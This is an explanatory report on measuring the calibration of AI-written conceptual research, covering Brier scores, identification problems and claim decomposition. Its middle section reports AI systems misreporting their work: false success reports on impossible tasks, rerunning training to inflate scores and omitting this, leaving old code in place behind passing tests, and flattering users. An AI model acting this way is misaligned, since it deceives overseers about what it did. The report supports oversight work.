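# Detecting overconfidence in AI-generated conceptual research

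## What calibration means when there is no answer key

Calibration is the match between the confidence that people or systems state and how often they turn out to be right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Researchers normally test whether an AI system's stated probabilities are calibrated by asking it questions to which they already know the answers. But AI systems now also write philosophy, decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) and alignment theory (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), and much of that work addresses questions to which nobody knows the answers. The overseer, meaning the person or team who must decide how far to trust the work, can't score its stated confidence against known answers, and first needs to know what such a score would measure.

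### Conceptual questions

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual, roughly, if nobody can realistically get at a ground truth for it and there is no widely accepted method of settling it, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. The last condition excludes questions like what Julius Caesar ate on a given morning, where the answer is also out of reach but arguing will not help.

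The standard examples come from philosophy, such as whether utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever produces the most good overall, is the best moral theory. Decision theory has Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take only a closed box or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. One-boxers point out that people who take only the closed box tend to get the million. Two-boxers reply that the contents of the closed box are already fixed, so taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more either way. In alignment, a typical conceptual question is whether some formal definition of "deception" covers everything that an overseer would want to count as being deceived.

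A question can be open without being conceptual. Cooper and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of a non-conceptual question while it was still unproved, because mathematicians agreed on what would settle it. Mathematicians had a verifier, a reliable procedure for checking whether an answer is right, before they had the answer.

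Many subjects mix the two kinds of question. In the theory of voting, proof can settle whether a given list of axioms is inconsistent, but which axioms a voting rule ought to satisfy is a conceptual question. Even the most rigorous work mixes them, as the Riemann hypothesis illustrates. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof in November 2026, made with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and came with no human-readable paper. Within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Software compiled the code, compared the theorem it proved with the official statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics,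 and ran the proof through several independent checkers. This did not establish that the official statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, so the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted the statement.

The checked code and the paper's claim can differ without anybody cheating. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on OpenAI's large release of AI-written mathematics, Kevin Buzzard noted that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem (quoted in theHigherGeometer (2026)). OpenAI had never said that it did. One of the papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, and the headline theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

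Researchers who automate the translation of English into formal mathematics treat faithfulness as a separate problem. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) instructs graders to judge whether a translation is faithful independently of whether the statement is true or its proof succeeds. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) built a partial test that compares the formal statement's logical consequences with those expected from the English sentence. On their benchmark, it caught 89.6% of the wrong translations, while checking only that the formal statement was well formed caught 41.2%. But they define a faithful translation by the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept, so the standard still depends on human judgement.

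Now suppose that an AI system proves that any agent meeting its formal definition of "corrigible" will let its operators switch it off. A proof checker can certify the theorem. Whether the definition captures what people mean by "corrigible", roughly "open to correction", is a conceptual question, and researchers agree about it far less than number theorists agree about the Riemann hypothesis. If the theorem deserves 99% confidence and the definition 60%, a practical conclusion that depends on both deserves at most 60%. An overseer who sees only the proof checker's certificate will easily mistake the theorem's 99% for the confidence that the conclusion deserves.

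### Calibration and its measures

A system is calibrated if 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Overconfidence is the average stated confidence minus the share of claims that are right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88% and they were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by nine percentage points.

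However, a system's average confidence can match its accuracy even when it is poorly calibrated. Suppose a system assigns 60% confidence to ten claims, all of them right, and 90% to another ten, of which five are right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, so its overconfidence by this measure is zero. Yet it is underconfident by 40 points on the first ten claims and overconfident by 40 points on the second ten.

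The Brier score works claim by claim. For a claim with stated probability p it is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong; the score for a set of claims is the average, and lower is better. A claim held at 90% costs 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so a single miss costs as much as 81 hits. For a large set of claims all held at p, of which a share q is right, the average comes to

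(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for miscalibration. The second remains even when the stated probability equals the share of claims that are right. If nine in ten of the claims held at 90% are right, the score is 0.09. If only six in ten are right, it is 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. Claims held at 90% score better than a constant 50% only if more than 70% of them are right.

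Calibration alone does little to help a reader decide which claims to believe. The system also needs discrimination, the ability to tell right claims from wrong ones. If twelve of twenty claims are right, a system that assigns 60% to all of them is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in sorting them, and its Brier score is 0.24. Another system assigns 90% to ten of the claims, nine of them right, and 30% to the other ten, three of them right. It is just as well calibrated, but it has a better Brier score of 0.15, and its reader can tell which ten claims are more likely to be wrong.

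Accuracy does not guarantee good probabilities either. On the benchmark in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate of fifteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 82.7% of the questions right, but Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.103. A human tester who got only 70.5% right did nearly as well, with a score of 0.105. The evidence on discrimination is mixed. The models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) showed no clear difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, whereas Michael and colleagues found that accuracy rose strongly with confidence. The tests used different models and questions, so an overseer facing a new kind of question should probably not assume that more confident claims are better.

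### Why unlabelled claims settle nothing

All of these measures require o, which is missing for a conceptual claim. Suppose an AI-written paper makes ten claims, each at 90%, and nobody can label any of them. Anywhere from zero to ten may be right. If all ten are right, the Brier score is 0.01 and the system was underconfident by ten points. If none are, the score is 0.81 and the system was overconfident by ninety. The stated probabilities are the same in both cases. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more data of the same sort does not solve it, because the overseer would learn nothing about the system's calibration from a hundred more unlabeled claims at 90%.

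*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) works through a case in which a system sorts ten items into two classes, putting four in class a and six in class b. Without those totals, there are 286 possible combinations of the answer key's class sizes and the system's number of correct answers in each class. The totals reduce these to 35, since anywhere from zero to four of the "a" answers and zero to six of the "b" answers may be right (5 × 7 = 35). But the remaining combinations still range from no correct answers to ten.

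Disagreement between two systems can reveal overconfidence without an answer key, because it rules out some of the scores they could have. Suppose two systems answer the same ten yes-or-no questions and disagree on four. Exactly one system is right on each of those four, so even if both are right on the other six, they have 16 right answers out of 20, or 80%. If both stated 90% confidence throughout, they were overconfident by at least ten points on average, though this calculation doesn't show which system was overconfident. If they had agreed on all ten questions, every score from zero to ten would still be possible. This asymmetry between disagreement and full agreement is central to Corrada-Emmanuel's paper.

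Going further requires an assumption, such as that one of two forecasters is calibrated. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under this assumption, the other forecaster's probabilities can be improved with certainty and without any labels if and only if the two sets of forecasts contradict each other, meaning that no pattern of outcomes could make both calibrated. In the paper's example, the first forecaster gives half of the investments a 10% chance of doubling and the other half a 70% chance, an average of 40%. The second gives every investment a 50% chance. If the second forecaster is calibrated, half of the investments double. Raising the first forecaster's figures to 20% and 80% then lowers the expected Brier score, where lower is better, by 0.01, however the successes are split between the two halves. If the first forecaster's average is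 correct instead, the same adjustment raises the score by 0.01. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so the gain depends entirely on the assumption about which forecaster to trust.

Every method for judging conceptual work has to draw on something outside the work itself. Questions with known answers indicate how a system's confidence usually compares with its accuracy, provided they resemble the conceptual questions in the relevant ways. Logical constraints link the probabilities of related claims, so a set of answers that violates them must contain a mistake. Other judges, human or artificial, can add verdicts, but these provide less evidence the more the judges' errors share a common cause. Organised criticism, such as debate or peer review, gives someone a reason to look for flaws, but surviving it supports a claim only if the critics would probably have found a flaw had there been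 one.

### Choosing what counts as right

So far the correct answer has been hidden, but some questions may not have one. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and finds that 52 of them compare the models' judgements with some reference standard. They argue that reasonable people can disagree on most complex moral problems, and that there is often no single correct answer to compare with. If so, "right 90% of the time" has no meaning for those problems, because the variable o has no value and calibration is undefined.

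Taking a vote does not solve this problem. Snoswell and colleagues note that different ways of pooling verdicts give different results, that there is no way to choose among them, and that the pooled view may be inconsistent. Suppose three people judge two premises and the conclusion that both are true. The first person accepts both premises and the conclusion. The second accepts only the first premise and the third accepts only the second, so both reject the conclusion. Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion.

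How far the objection reaches is debatable. Snoswell and colleagues write only about ethics and exempt extreme cases. A particular AI system presumably either is or isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective), though it may be very hard to find out which. But whether a given definition of scheming is the best one looks much more like the cases they have in mind.

An overseer can still calculate calibration by specifying, before anyone assigns a probability, which event the probability refers to. The event could be that the claim is true, that informed experts would accept it, or that the argument for it survives criticism.

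An overseer's ultimate concern is usually whether a claim is true, especially when a mistaken safety argument could lead someone to deploy a dangerous system. But calibration against truth can't be assessed for questions that have no fact of the matter. When there is a fact, nobody can observe it, so an estimate of calibration is only as good as the assumptions behind it.

Expert verdicts, by contrast, are observable. The overseer convenes a panel, gives it time and the relevant literature, and records whether most members accept the claim. A system is then calibrated at 90% if panels accept nine in ten of the claims it holds with 90% confidence. This rewards skill at predicting panels. Experts with the same training may share a mistake, and a system that had picked up their habits would score well for repeating it, while a correct claim that the field had not yet accepted would count as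 an error. The result also depends heavily on who is invited. For a paper defending one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, a panel of one-boxers and a panel of two-boxers would probably reach opposite verdicts.

Testing whether a claim survives criticism means judging the argument rather than the conclusion. Cooper and colleagues, who had experts rate critiques of philosophical texts, hold that arguments are easier to judge. Deciding whether utilitarianism is correct, for example, is much harder than seeing that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare misses a text that defends utilitarianism only for finite cases. In one instance, Cooper's raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. In ethics, Snoswell and colleagues similarly propose asking whether a system is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within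 an acceptable range, it gives adequate reasons for them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. But raters cannot always avoid judging the conclusion. As Cooper and colleagues acknowledge, if a text rests entirely on one-boxing and a critique simply denies that one-boxing is right, rating the critique means taking a side.

This target also leaves out every flaw that the critics missed, so a survival rate means little without a record of who the critics were and how long they looked. It also lacks a consistency check that truth would provide, because two incompatible conclusions cannot both be true, but good arguments for each may well survive all the critics' objections. A system that assigns 90% to the case for one-boxing and 90% to the case for two-boxing is incoherent if the figures are probabilities of truth, but it may be perfectly calibrated if they are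 probabilities of survival.

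## How AI systems overclaim in open-ended research

Before testing a particular AI system, an overseer can learn a lot from how similar systems have behaved on work that people checked. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, coding and machine-learning research. AI systems often overclaim in this work, but they do so in several ways, and a method that catches one kind may miss the others.

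### Four faults that look alike

Suppose an AI-written paper proposes a definition of deception and contains the sentence "We tested the definition against twelve known counterexamples, and it clearly handles all of them." In fact the definition fails on two.

The system may have made an honest mistake about those two cases and been too sure of its answer. If asked how likely the definition is to handle all twelve, it would still say 95%. Or the system may have been less sure than it sounded. It would say 60% if asked, but its confident style, in this case the word "clearly", leads readers to assume something like 90%. A third possibility is that the system tested only seven of the cases, which makes the sentence a false report of its work. Finally, the user may have mentioned that she was fond of the definition, and the system would have found both failures if she had said she doubted it.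 Researchers usually call this kind of flattery sycophancy.

The first two faults add up. Suppose readers infer 90% confidence from the text, the system would give 60% if asked, and claims of this sort are right half the time. A reader who trusts the text is then overconfident by 40 points, 30 from the style and 10 from the system's own misjudgement. Asking the system for probabilities removes the 30 points due to style, but it doesn't correct a false report. A reader who believes in five tests that never took place will misjudge the evidence whatever probability the system gives.

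Each fault also needs a different comparison to expose it. For style, the overseer compares the text with the probabilities the system gives when asked. For a false report, she compares the report with the log of what the system did. For flattery, she asks the same question twice, with opposite hints about what the user believes, and checks whether the answer changes. Only detecting an honest mistake requires knowing the right answer, so she can detect the other three in conceptual work even without an answer key.

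### False reports of work done

Impossible coding tasks give the cleanest measurements, because every report of success on them is false. Anthropic and OpenAI both published results from such tasks in their 2026 system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe how they tested a model. By default, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases, meaning that it tried to pass the tests without a real solution. GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had completed the task in 29% of samples. Only the GPT-5.5 figure measures false reports directly, so the figures can't be used to rank the two models. A model may cheat and disclose it, or falsely report success without having cheated.

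The share of all success reports that are false depends on how many of the tasks are impossible, so neither figure gives it directly. Suppose GPT-5.5 completes every possible task and reports it truthfully, but falsely reports success on 29% of the impossible ones. If one task in ten is impossible, about 3% of its success reports are false (0.029 out of 0.929). If eight in ten are impossible, 54% are false (0.232 out of 0.432). A rate of false reporting that is a nuisance in routine programming could therefore make most success reports false on research problems at the limit of what a system can do.

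*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research organisation Epoch AI that was much closer to real research. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access, and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. It compared their methods with a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of the human technique's gains on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch excluded out-of-scope improvements and allowed for the method's slower training.

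Both models nevertheless reported better results than they had achieved. When they failed to make progress, they reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. If a method has no effect and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the baseline. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, so a misunderstanding of the statistics does not fully explain the overclaiming. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the metrics, while Sol's write-up omitted them.

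The two models also described their mechanisms at length, though the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged earlier work that their own reasoning showed they had used. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue; they misled by omission. In a later run, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by rebuilding part of the human technique, which it had probably memorised in training, but its account did not mention the technique. These findings come from one research task and a handful of models, so they can't establish how often this happens. They do show that a reader can check every sentence of a write-up and still be misled.

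The fullest account of such behaviour is *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), in which Ryan Greenblatt describes his own experience of using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult tasks. He found that the models often stopped early and said they had finished, and that they tended to skip the parts that were hardest to do and hardest to check. In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled simultaneous operations. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests all passed because the code they tested had not changed, and the model described the leftover code as "backward compatibility".

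One direct question was often enough to get an accurate report. When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not. Another time, a model showed him a neatly formatted sample from a dataset of multi-step questions without mentioning that the questions revealed part of their answers. When he asked whether it noticed any issues, it immediately named that one. Honest mistakes would not be so easy to correct just by asking, so these cases look much more like false reports.

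Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer was of limited help. Reviewers that relied on the first model's write-up were often misled by it, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. He also found that reviewers' quality ratings could correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because runs that cheated looked better despite accomplishing less.

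Greenblatt did not count these faults systematically. He says he uses AI in ways that make them more common and easier to see, with long autonomous runs on hard tasks that are difficult to check. Others had told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less. Still, one LessWrong commenter disputed the mood of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* but none of its specific claims. The commenter works at an AI company and sometimes describes current systems as pretty well aligned.

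### Mistakes that look like results

A false proof, by contrast, may leave no sign of error in the log. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five conjectures from their own specialty, combinatorial optimisation. They intended the conjectures to be easy enough for a strong student to prove within a day, and supplied one or two relevant papers but no hints. They checked each proof by hand. GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs for three of the five, and for one of these three it refuted the conjecture the researchers had in mind and proved a different bound.

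GPT-5 failed on the other two problems, both of which required combining ideas from different proofs. Its false proofs at first looked convincing to two experts, who found the deep flaws only after detailed examination. Feldman and Karbasi didn't ask GPT-5 how likely its proofs were to be correct, so we can't tell from their results whether it would have given a false proof a 95% chance of being right or merely wrote it in the confident style of a mathematics paper.

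Even the successes contained small overclaims. GPT-5 called its first proof self-contained, but it had only explained how to adapt someone else's. It also appealed to a "standard mask bound", a name neither researcher had heard, and used an inequality without checking that the required condition held. The bound was true and the conclusion stood, but a reader who took these phrases as signs of careful work would have been misled about how carefully it was done.

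Two failures out of five are not evidence of current error rates, because the experiment used a model from 2025 and AI systems have since proved far harder theorems. The finding that the flaws were hard to spot is more likely to still hold. Specialists needed a detailed reading to find them, even in mathematics, where a flaw is usually beyond dispute once someone points it out.

More recent models still make mistakes of interpretation. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch's researchers graded AI work by hand against the standards they apply to their own staff. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the test covered six models and 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6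 Astra capped the tested models' output length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

This may well have been an honest mistake. Every number in the result was accurate, but the interpretation was wrong. Overseers of conceptual research should worry about this kind of mistake most.

In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six systems met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work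 by humans.

That last result bears directly on confidence, because the obvious way to assess a system's paper is to ask the system how good it is. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a larger study in which Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that more capable ones were no less biased towards their own work and could be more biased. An overseer therefore can't assume that the next model will fix the problem. This bias counts as an honest mistake rather than flattery, because the system is overrating its own work, not deferring to the reader.

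*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) had language models do conceptual analysis, the traditional philosophical method of defining a concept and testing the definition against cases. One copy of a model proposed counterexamples to a definition, and another repaired the definition. They repeated this for thousands of rounds across 20 concepts. For example, an honest error about the date is a good counterexample to the definition "a lie is a false statement", and the repair is to require that the speaker believes the statement to be false. A sincere promise that the speaker later breaks is a bad counterexample, because it was not a lie when she made it. If the model accepts it anyway, it adds an unnecessary clause to the definition.

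Human experts rejected many of the counterexamples. A model acting as judge also rejected many, but it accepted about twice as many as the experts did. The experts therefore rejected at least about half of the counterexamples the model accepted, and more than that if the model rejected some that they accepted. On individual cases, the experts agreed moderately with each other and with the model, so the model's verdicts were informative even though it accepted too many. Over successive rounds, the definitions got longer but no more accurate.

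Drucker and Mahowald measured mistaken judgements rather than stated confidence, but their result undermines a natural reason for confidence. Extra rounds of objection and repair only made the definitions in their experiment longer, although a definition that has gone through fifty rounds looks much better tested than one that has gone through three. The model judge was also too easily persuaded that a definition had failed. An AI system can overclaim for an objection as readily as for a theory, and experts who rate critiques face the same problem.

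### Confident style and flattery

Greenblatt almost never saw a model express unprompted doubt about whether it had done a good job. Models claimed success or attributed failure to something outside their control, sometimes calling a result impossible when it was only hard. Yet Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models he used, was the best calibrated on ConfidenceBench. These observations are compatible because the benchmark required a probability for each answer, while his projects left it to the model whether and how to report uncertainty. Good calibration on stated probabilities is therefore no reason to trust the tone of a report by the same system.

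It is unclear how much of the gap is due to style. The benchmark's questions have short answers, and good calibration on those may not carry over to a week's worth of programming. To separate style from poor calibration, someone would have to ask the model for probabilities about its own long projects and then check them. Greenblatt's direct questions come close to such a test, and the quick admissions they drew suggest that the model could express much of the missing doubt when asked.

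There is less evidence about flattery in research, because none of the studies above varied what the reader wanted to hear. Greenblatt found that models responded much more readily to a hint from a human user than to the same point from an AI reviewer, and that they sometimes took a request to look for issues as a hint that there was one. If a model does this, asking it to criticise a paper will produce criticism whether or not the paper deserves any. That complicates the advice to question the system directly. An overseer who asks "Are there any issues?" about a flawed dataset should ask the same question about a sound one and compare the answers.

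The problem can be measured, at least in simpler settings. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, list sycophancy and deception among the failures that have public benchmarks. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten such failures. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, including on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, and beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each.

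### Where the confidence was deserved

That study is also a reason not to distrust all AI research. The agents' methods worked, and this could be checked against a benchmark without relying on the agents' own claims.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, contributed by experts, each of which a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. One problem is to adapt a published gravitational calculation from five spacetime dimensions to four, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day. The researchers turned the answers into numbers that an agent could not guess, and graded only the numbers. With web search and the ability to run code, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under three dollars per problem. Without web access, it got 92% right.

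Several of its answers that the graders first marked wrong turned out to be right and exposed errors in the experts' solutions. Such errors affect any measurement of overconfidence that relies on an answer key. Suppose a system states 98% confidence on each of 50 problems and gets 49 right, but the key is wrong on three of those 49. The graders will record 46 right answers, or 92%, and conclude that the system is overconfident by six points, when the whole gap comes from errors in the key. Ambiguity in the questions has a similar effect. Chandra and colleagues found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, and widened the grading key to allow for the agents' choices.

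The grading covered answers, not probabilities, so the result shows high accuracy rather than good calibration. An overseer who reflexively distrusted these answers and gave each one only a 70% chance of being correct would get a Brier score of about 0.10, against 0.02 for one who assigned 98% (lower is better). She would be underconfident by 28 percentage points, more than most of the overconfidence researchers have measured in the models.

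Some systems deserve less trust than others on these problems. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, got 54% right with web access. Answers may also have leaked, because several of the experts used AI tools when working out their own solutions.

### From checkable tasks to conceptual ones

A system that is right about quantum field theory 98% of the time may still be unreliable in philosophy. Chandra and colleagues point out that before anyone can do a calculation with a checkable answer, someone has to build a theory, ask the right question of it and turn the question into a calculation. Conceptual research consists largely of these earlier steps, but the test begins after them, with problems described as "turn-the-crank" research. Despite these scores, autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

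The same division appears in decision theory. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, tested models on 407 multiple-choice questions about situations such as an agent facing a predictor or a near copy of itself. These questions have right answers, and Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them. The score excludes another 130 questions about models' attitudes in decision theory. On a separate test of judging conceptual arguments, the best models as of August 2026 were still well below the level the researchers estimated was attainable, though scores had been rising steadily. So a system can be nearly perfect at working out what a theory implies but distinctly worse at judging arguments for and against it, and a reader who sees it work out the implications will probably overestimate how well it judges the arguments.

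METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, drew a similar contrast in its *Frontier Risk Report* for February to March 2026, which Cooper and colleagues quote. It found that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts, but public anecdotes indicated that they were exceptionally strong where progress is easy to verify and many approaches are easy to try. Worse judgement amounts to overconfidence only if agents state their judgements as firmly as their verified results, and Greenblatt's experience suggests that they do.

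He also offers a guess about why the problem should be worse in conceptual work. Companies train models partly by rewarding outputs that graders rate highly, so when graders can't easily tell good work from work that only looks good, training rewards looking good. In his experience, the models barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks, though he thinks this has partly separate causes. In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that the faults he described would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks as hard to check as his own. He thought similar faults would very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and checking work is hardly easier than producing it. Both forecasts are one person's judgement. If his guess about training is right, improvement on coding tasks will make AI systems look more trustworthy in general without making them much better at philosophy.

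These faults probably do not all carry over equally well to conceptual research. Whether a system read a paper or tried a counterexample is as checkable in ethics as in programming, so evidence about false reports of what it did should transfer fairly directly, even if the rates do not. Evidence about honest mistakes transfers much less, because mistakes in conceptual arguments are harder to establish. The flaws that Feldman and Karbasi found in GPT-5's proofs left little room for dispute, but what a philosopher takes to be a flaw in an argument for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem may only reflect her own preference for two-boxing.

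Overclaiming is a particular worry when a task is impossible. Drucker and Mahowald observed that some concepts resisted any stable definition. There may likewise be no good definition of "deception" that covers every case, and an overseer can't know this in advance, as the designers of an impossible coding test can. If AI systems' tendency to report success on impossible tasks extends to requests like this, they will return a polished definition anyway.

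## Turning a research text into claims with stated confidence

AI-written papers seldom state probabilities. To test whether a paper is overconfident, the overseer first has to break it into individual claims and attach a probability to each. For most claims she will have two figures, the confidence the prose conveys and the probability the model gives when asked. How she splits the text and assigns the probabilities can change the measured overconfidence by tens of percentage points.

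### Splitting the text

A long paper may contain hundreds of claims, so a reviewer will usually work from a sample. Before she reads the paper, she should choose a sampling rule, such as taking the abstract, the conclusion and ten random paragraphs. If she selects passages as she reads, she will probably pick the ones that catch her eye, and those are unlikely to be typical.

Suppose a passage makes this argument. An AI model told a user that it had deleted a file. The model internally represented this statement as false and made it to stop her from checking. That is clearly deception, and deceiving a user is wrong even when it doesn't harm her. Developers should therefore train models not to make such reports.

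The overseer, or a model working for her, splits the text into claims that someone could accept or reject one at a time. The sentence about what the model represented and why it spoke contains two such claims, and there may be good evidence for only one of them. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that an AI checker tended to accept a multi-part statement when the evidence supported only part of it. *Claim Extraction for Fact-Checking* (2025) adds that each claim should make sense out of context and stay faithful to the source, and that the list should cover the source's assertions.

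The passage also needs an unstated premise, that developers should train models not to do things that are wrong in this way. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) describes a way to find such gaps. A model identifies the main conclusion, then the parts of the text that support or attack it, then whatever supports or attacks those, and finally the unstated premises behind each inference. *ReviewScore* (2025) adds two checks. The system translates the argument into formal logic to test whether the conclusion follows, and a judge model tests whether the reconstruction still matches the original. If either check fails, the system tries again. Adding the premise "if all this is true, so is the conclusion" makes any argument valid. *ReviewScore* notes that such additions are often trivially true, but in philosophy the whole dispute may be about one of them.

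The overseer then sorts the claims and records how confident the prose sounds:

| Claim | Kind | Confidence in the prose |
|---|---|---|
| The model represented its statement as false. | Empirical premise | Near 100% |
| It made the statement to stop the user from checking. | Empirical premise | Near 100% |
| Making such a statement for that reason is deception. | Claim that a definition fits a concept | Near 100% ("clearly") |
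| Deceiving a user is wrong even when it does her no harm. | Appeal to intuition | Near 100% |
| Developers should train models not to do what is wrong in this way. | Appeal to intuition | None (unstated) |
| The conclusion follows from these five premises. | Deductive step | Near 100% ("therefore") |
| Developers should train models not to make such reports. | Bottom-line conclusion | Near 100% |

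Sorting the claims by kind matters because they can't all be tested the same way. Experiments can provide evidence about the empirical premises, and a proof checker can determine whether the deductive step is valid, but neither can test the claim about deception or the appeals to intuition, which are conceptual. A system may be well calibrated on empirical and deductive claims but badly calibrated on conceptual ones, so the overseer should report calibration separately for each kind.

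### How confident the prose sounds

The simplest way to turn hedging words into numbers is to look up the average probability readers assign to them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a meta-analysis that gives these averages for 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". But readers can interpret the same words differently. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably be read as either 30% or 70% confidence.

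Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore treat the confidence of a sentence as a distribution of probabilities across readers. They use a Beta distribution, whose parameters α and β give a mean of α/(α + β). For a given mean, a larger sum α + β indicates that readers agree more. For example, α = 7 and β = 3 give a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, while α = 70 and β = 30 give the same mean and a standard deviation of about 5 points.

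To estimate the spread, three small language models rated each sentence three times, judging its wording and ignoring whether it was true. Their ratings tracked those of human readers closely, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The models had instructions to score a sentence without hedges near 100. That works for quiz answers, but philosophers often state a premise flatly just to see what follows from it, so the overseer should check whether the author is asserting it.

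Yeh and colleagues then correct the wording. On questions with known answers, they fit a curve that turns the mean reading μ into a better-calibrated figure μ′:

logit(μ′) = w · logit(μ) + b,

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. If w = 1 and b = −1, for example, a sentence that sounds 90% sure should sound 77% sure. The system looks up hedging expressions that readers interpret as about that confident, and a model rewrites the sentence with them. Across three question-answering benchmarks and five model families, this reduced the calibration error of the wording by up to 58%. A curve fitted on one benchmark also helped on the others, but all of them have answer keys. For conceptual work, an overseer can use the method to measure how confident the prose sounds, but she has no labels from which to fit the correction.

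*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether a model's hedges, such as "perhaps", each go with a consistent level of confidence. It covered 13 models and 11 datasets, and measured confidence by agreement across repeated answers. The confidence that went with a hedge on one set of questions predicted the model's confidence on similar questions with an average error of 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. On a different dataset, the average error rose to between 12 and 29 points. The models also barely distinguished one hedge from another. An overseer therefore can't learn what a model's hedges mean from its answers to trivia questions and apply those meanings to its philosophy.

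### Asking for a probability

An alternative is to ask the model how likely the claim is to be true. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* describes mixed early results from this approach. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the percentages chat models stated were better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that the stated percentages still tended to be overconfident, possibly because models imitate how people talk about uncertainty.

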